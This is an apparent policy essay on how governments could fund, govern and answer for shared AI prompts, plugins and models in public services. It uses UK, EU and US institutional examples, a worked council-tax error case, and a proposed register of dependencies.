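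Since 2014, sponsors have paid contributors to write security fixes for older Debian versions, a dull task that attracted few volunteers. Robertson (2026), in *Who pays for the next pull request review?*, cites this scheme and the PHP Foundation as examples of paid open-source work and suggests that organisations budget for code review. Paying for work that volunteers avoid, such as retesting 66 prompts after a model update, seems less likely to displace them.

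Steering by funders is harder to prevent, because a funder tends to pay for what it needs. A ministry that funds a shared benefits plugin might want new features for its own forms while a security repair that other users need has to wait. PHP deals with this partly by keeping its security team separate from the foundation that pays some of the team's members. Public bodies could do something similar by funding a fixed number of hours for repairs, reviews and retesting, and letting the maintainers decide which faults to fix first.

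## Who should run and answer for a shared component

Even if 200 councils jointly pay for repairs to one plugin, somebody has to decide what goes into the next release, and a resident who loses money because of a bad release needs to know where to complain. Governments already rely on four kinds of organisation for shared systems: a unit of central government, a body that several governments own together, a consortium of countries under European law, and a private company under special supervision.

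| Question | Central unit | Jointly owned body | Multi-country consortium | Supervised private supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Taxpayers, or user bodies through charges | Member governments, through fees | Member countries, plus grants | Customers |
| Who may change the component? | The unit | The body's staff, within priorities the members set | The consortium, or the projects it supports | The supplier |
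| Who can refuse a change? | Nobody, if the service is live, though users may leave | Members by vote, and each operator by not installing it | Members by vote | Customers, if their contract allows it |
| Who answers to a citizen who is harmed? | The body that used it, and sometimes the unit's department | The body that used it | The body that used it | The body that used it |
| What if the owner disappears? | Ministers give the work to someone else | Each member keeps its own installation | Members wind it up under its statutes | The service may stop |

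### Central units and their changing owners

Britain's central unit, the Government Digital Service (GDS), decides what instructions GOV.UK Chat receives and when Pay and Notify change. A council that dislikes a change to one of these services can object or stop using the service, but it cannot keep the old version.

The i.AI team, which built Redbox and Extract, has moved repeatedly within government. According to Bew's *Welcome to the i.AI* (2024), the Deputy Prime Minister set it up in 2023, and it was in the science department by July 2024. It joined the Government Digital Service (GDS) in January 2025. The team has about 60 people, most from outside the civil service, according to the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence's *About us*. GDS's *The Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* (2025) credits it with 22 prototypes.

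In July 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the science department. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) assigns GDS to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) and "public sector AI adoption" to the Cabinet Office. It does not mention i.AI, which belonged to GDS but worked on AI adoption. A council considering whether to rely on Extract could not tell from the announcement which minister would decide the tool's future.

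*Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns* (Civil Service World, 2026) reports that Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, warned that the departments inheriting DSIT's work might lack the capacity for it. A fuller breakdown that ministers published in September showed that DCMS had received digital government and cyber security, and that the Prime Minister's office would lead on AI in the civil service. *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) reports that a "small number of policy areas" and some staff had still not been reassigned nearly two months after the abolition.

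The services seem to have kept running. The Government Digital Service (GDS) page on GOV.UK already lists DCMS as the parent department and announces a safer way for 23 million people to sign in to government services, but it still directs press and freedom-of-information enquiries to the abolished department. Divided authority is a more lasting problem than outdated contact details. Civil Service World's *AI strategy is only as strong as its digital and data foundations* (2026) argues that separating AI policy from digital and data policy makes good decisions harder. For example, if GDS wanted to replace the model behind GOV.UK Chat, one department would be responsible for the chatbot and another for AI adoption.

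The same reorganisation created an agency to run pensions, recruitment and other shared services at arm's length from ministers. Ministers could have it run shared AI tools too. Because the agency has its own management, reorganising departments should disrupt it less, although a later government could close it.

In the United States, GSA has been the only owner of USAi since its launch. Since September 2026, agencies have had to pay a "platform fee plus passthrough usage costs", according to Will (2026), in *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*. The passthrough costs are presumably what the model companies charge for each agency's use, which GSA passes on. GSA did not give Will any amounts.

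Charging agencies gives them some influence over GSA, because it now loses income when one leaves. But if the fee has to cover fixed costs, each agency that leaves raises the bill for the rest. Large agencies with their own engineers can leave most easily, so the smallest agencies could end up with the highest bills.

### Joint ownership of X-Road

X-Road is software that lets one public body's computers request data from another's, for instance when a benefits office needs an address from the population register. Estonia has used it since 2001, and Finland later adopted it. In 2017 the two countries founded the Nordic Institute for Interoperability Solutions (NIIS), a non-profit association in Tallinn, to develop one version together. Iceland has since joined. The members fund the institute and set its priorities, and its staff manage the core code.

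Each country runs its own installation, and a national operator decides when to install a new release. A country can therefore refuse a change for a while, though it can't expect the institute to support old releases forever. If the members dissolved the institute, Estonian and Finnish offices could keep exchanging data, because the institute does not run their servers. The code has an open licence, so another organisation could take over its maintenance if it had people who knew the code well.

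Public bodies in many other countries use X-Road without paying fees or having a vote. This puts little burden on the members as long as these outside users don't need much help, but the members' priorities come first.

X-Road is a good precedent for plugins that connect assistants to public records, because they do much the same job, but it is a weaker one for prompts. X-Road can deliver a message regardless of its meaning, whereas a benefits prompt has to state the rules, which differ between Estonia and Finland. English councils could share more, since they apply national rules to housing benefit. However, 200 councils could not negotiate until they all agreed, as three governments can, so they would have to vote. If 101 of them could impose a new prompt on the other 99, each council's right to stay on the old version would matter a great deal.

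### The European digital commons consortium

A European digital infrastructure consortium is a legal body that three or more EU countries can create with the European Commission's approval. France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands founded one for digital commons, with its seat in Paris. The Commission approved it in October 2025, and the members launched it that December. Their opening plans included help finding money, expert advice, a forum for people who build open software, and a regular report on the state of digital commons.

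All this could help maintainers, including those of a prompt collection like Prompt Commons. But these plans provide little evidence of how a consortium would handle a faulty release that 300 public bodies were using, because a late report doesn't interrupt anyone's service.

The legal form gives several countries one organisation that can sign contracts and employ people. Before it starts work, the founders must agree on voting rules and on how to wind it up. Member countries must hold most of the votes, so a company that joins cannot take control. The members' liability for the consortium's debts is normally limited to what they have contributed. This makes it easier for finance ministries to join, but the consortium might be unable to pay a large claim.

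### Supervision of critical suppliers

Financial regulators worried about shared suppliers before most of government did, because many banks use the same cloud companies. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, European supervisors can designate a technology supplier as critical to finance. They consider how many important firms depend on the supplier and how hard it would be to replace. They designated the first 19 suppliers in November 2025, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but no specialist AI developers such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

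Supervisors can inspect a designated supplier, demand information and recommend changes. They can fine it for refusing to cooperate with an inspection, but they cannot order it to follow a recommendation. As a last resort, national authorities can make banks stop using the supplier. This threat is weakest against the suppliers that banks depend on most, because a bank with no alternative would suffer more from the order than from the original fault.

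Britain has a similar regime under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023. The Treasury designates suppliers, and the financial regulators then set rules for them and can investigate them. The rules took effect in January 2025. A year later the Treasury had not designated any suppliers, and the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the delay.

Neither regime protects public services directly. A council may benefit if Amazon improves a data centre to satisfy banking supervisors, but those supervisors do not ask how many councils use it. General cyber security law comes closer. The EU's NIS2 directive places security duties on central governments and cloud companies, but it has no procedure for designating a company on the grounds that too many public bodies rely on it. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would let regulators designate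 critical suppliers to essential services such as hospitals and power companies, but not designate a company for its importance to ministries or councils.

The Cabinet Office monitors a few dozen "strategic suppliers" to government, but as a large customer, not a regulator. It can ask for information while negotiating a contract but has less power to get it afterwards. A law modelled on DORA would fill that gap for hosting services and large models. It would be far too burdensome for a volunteer who maintains a plugin or a borough that publishes 66 prompts, and either might respond by taking the work offline.

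### Four parties to one wrong answer

Whichever organisation runs a shared prompt, its effects reach residents through several parties. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) distinguish four roles: developers train a model, deployers adapt it for a particular use, users put the system to work, and recipients experience the results. For a shared benefits prompt, the model supplier is the developer, the prompt's author and the assistant's operator are both deployers, the council is the user, and the resident is the recipient.

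No single organisation knows the whole system. The supplier knows the model's weaknesses but doesn't know that a council uses it for benefits advice. The council, which knows its residents, may never have read the prompt. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a user may be unaware of a risk: companies keep what they know confidential, the people who created the risk have not noticed it, or the risk comes from combining parts that work well separately. For example, if a prompt asks for one-sentence answers and a knowledge base puts every exception to a rule in a separate paragraph, the resulting advice could leave out all the exceptions.

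Reed and colleagues would keep the user primarily responsible, but hold the other parties accountable according to what each contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. Microsoft funded the research, although the proposal would extend regulation to companies like Microsoft. The paper covers online platforms, data protection, finance and the EU's AI Act, and is mostly about AI that acts without human approval. Where an official makes the final decision, Reed and colleagues think using AI does not change who is responsible, even if the official is tempted to approve everything. Their argument for spreading responsibility therefore applies better to plugins that change case records than to a prompt that drafts a letter for someone to sign.

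Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, also insists that government cannot pass public responsibility on to vendors or subcontractors. Xavier wants each public body to write down who does what, much like the responsibility map that Stinckwich and colleagues propose for digital public goods, but does not test the idea. For a shared benefits prompt, a reasonable division would be:

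- The author answers for a wrong rule in the text.
- The operator answers for changing a live prompt without notice, or for failing to withdraw a bad version.
- The model supplier answers for changes in the model that it did not announce and for known faults that it kept quiet about.
- The council answers for its own edits, for ignoring a correction and for using the prompt where it does not fit. It also answers to the resident for everything above, and can then try to recover the cost.

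The last rule matters most to the resident, who cannot be expected to find out which of the four made the mistake.

### A wrong answer about council tax in England

English law already works largely this way. Councils in England offer council tax reductions to people with low incomes. Suppose one council's scheme has an income limit of £420 a week after tax, and a resident earns £440 before tax and about £400 after it, so she qualifies. But the council uses a shared prompt with the wrong word, so its assistant compares the limit with her income before tax.

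In one version, she applies and the council refuses her application after an official relies on the assistant. She can write to the council to dispute the refusal, and if it rejects her argument or doesn't reply within two months, she can appeal to the Valuation Tribunal for England. The tribunal will ask what the scheme requires and what she earns. She doesn't have to prove that the prompt was wrong or find out who wrote it, and blaming a library in London or a team in Whitehall won't help the council.

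The council also cannot claim that the software made the decision. Under the Local Government Act 1972, a council can delegate its functions to a committee, an officer or another council, and a chatbot is none of these. If officials treat its answer as final without considering the case themselves, a court might find the decision unlawful for that reason alone.

The Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 on a related problem with Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age. The benefit's rules and software counted some claimants as having two months' pay in one month because their payday fell close to the end of the assessment period. The government argued that an exception would complicate a largely automated system, but the court found it irrational not to fix the problem. The minister responsible for the benefit had to answer for the problem, however difficult the software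 was to change.

In the other version, the resident asks the council's chatbot whether she qualifies, is wrongly told that she doesn't, and so doesn't apply. This is much worse for her because she has no refusal to appeal against. If the reduction was worth £12 a week and she discovers the mistake after a year, she has lost £624. The council's scheme may allow backdating, but often only for a limited period. The council could also choose to put things right using its general power to reduce anyone's council tax bill.

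If it doesn't, she can complain to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman. The ombudsman can treat wrong advice as a fault and recommend an apology and a payment. Councils nearly always comply, although they do not have to. She would need evidence of what the chatbot told her, and unless she took a screenshot, the council's log may be the only record.

She could sue instead, but a court would ask whether the council had taken responsibility for the accuracy of a free chatbot and whether it was reasonable for her to rely on it. Few people would risk legal costs over £624. A claim against the author would be weaker still, because she and the author have had no dealings. She would also have little case against the model supplier, because the model followed its prompt exactly.

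The ombudsman for councils cannot investigate a central government department. If GDS had written the prompt, a complaint about GDS would have to go through a member of Parliament to a different ombudsman. The councils' ombudsman might therefore find fault with 20 councils without examining the team that wrote the sentence they all used.

A joint fund would be a simpler way to pay for such mistakes. In the earlier example, 200 councils used the wrong prompt for four weeks and gave 2,400 residents a wrong answer. If a tenth of those residents lost £624 each, the total would be about £150,000, or £750 per council. The councils could pay residents from the fund first and settle the author's share later. If the team that maintains the prompt also had to pay into the fund after each mistake, it would have a good reason to test its work.

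### What a register of dependencies would reveal

Nobody can run such a fund, or even notice the mistake, without knowing that the 200 councils share a prompt. Each council gave a wrong answer to about 12 residents. If one in 20 of those residents complains, a given council has a 54% chance of receiving no complaints, and only about 24 of the 200 councils receive two or more. Together, the councils would receive about 120 complaints about the same sentence, and anyone who could see them all would find the fault quickly.

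A regulator would therefore need a register of which public bodies depend on which components. A list of contracts is not enough, because different suppliers can rely on the same component. Suppose 300 councils buy assistants from six suppliers, with 50 councils each. Each supplier serves about 17% of the councils. But if four of the assistants run on the same model, a fault in that model could affect 200 councils, or 67%. If five run on the same cloud, an outage there could stop the assistants at 250 councils, or 83%.

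Finance has a working example. DORA requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts and give it to their supervisors, who used these registers to choose the 19 critical suppliers. For important functions, a firm has to list subcontractors as well as the company it pays. It also has to record how hard the service would be to replace and whether it has an exit plan. A register for shared AI components would need some additions:

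- the exact version of each prompt, plugin and model
- whether the body uses a live service or its own copy
- the knowledge base and host behind the service
- the fallback, and the date when staff last tested it.

Existing AI registers record some of this, but none of the main ones makes it easy to count the organisations that depend on a given component. The detailed GOV.UK Chat record comes from the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, but teams describe their systems largely in their own words, so one may give a model's full name and another may write "a large language model". The standard is compulsory for central departments and some other national bodies, but not for councils. It is also aimed at tools that affect the public, so a prompt that staff copy from a library will rarely appear.

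US federal agencies publish inventories of how they use AI, including whether they built or bought each system. The inventories have no common reference numbers for the models, prompts and plugins behind those uses, so someone who wanted to know how many agencies relied on one plugin would have to ask the agencies.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to recording a dependency. Once its rules on high-risk systems apply, public bodies that use such a system will have to register their use and link to the provider's entry. It should then be possible to count the public bodies that use the same product to assess benefit claims. But entries do not have to identify the general-purpose model inside the product, so two products built on the same model would look unrelated. Most chatbots that only answer general questions would not be in the high-risk part of the database.

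A complete register would also help attackers, since it would show them which component to tamper with for the greatest effect. Financial supervisors keep their registers confidential and publish only the list of critical suppliers. A government could do the same and also publish totals, such as the share of councils that depend on the most common model. These totals could trigger the automatic rules that Xavier proposes. For example, once half of all councils relied on one model for benefits advice, each of them might have to test a fallback every year.

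Filling in the register could easily become a burden. If 300 councils each use 20 components and spend half an hour on every entry, that takes 3,000 hours, nearly two people's working time for a year, and the entries start to go out of date at once. It would be quicker to ask the operators of live services, who already know their users. GOV.UK Pay, for example, publishes a list of the organisations that take payments through it. Operators of shared plugins and knowledge bases could send a regulator the same kind of list every month, along with the names of the models and hosts they rely on.

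Copied prompts are harder to trace. A library could ask councils to leave an email address when they take one, but some people would not bother, and a prompt that one housing officer emails to another would still not appear in the register.
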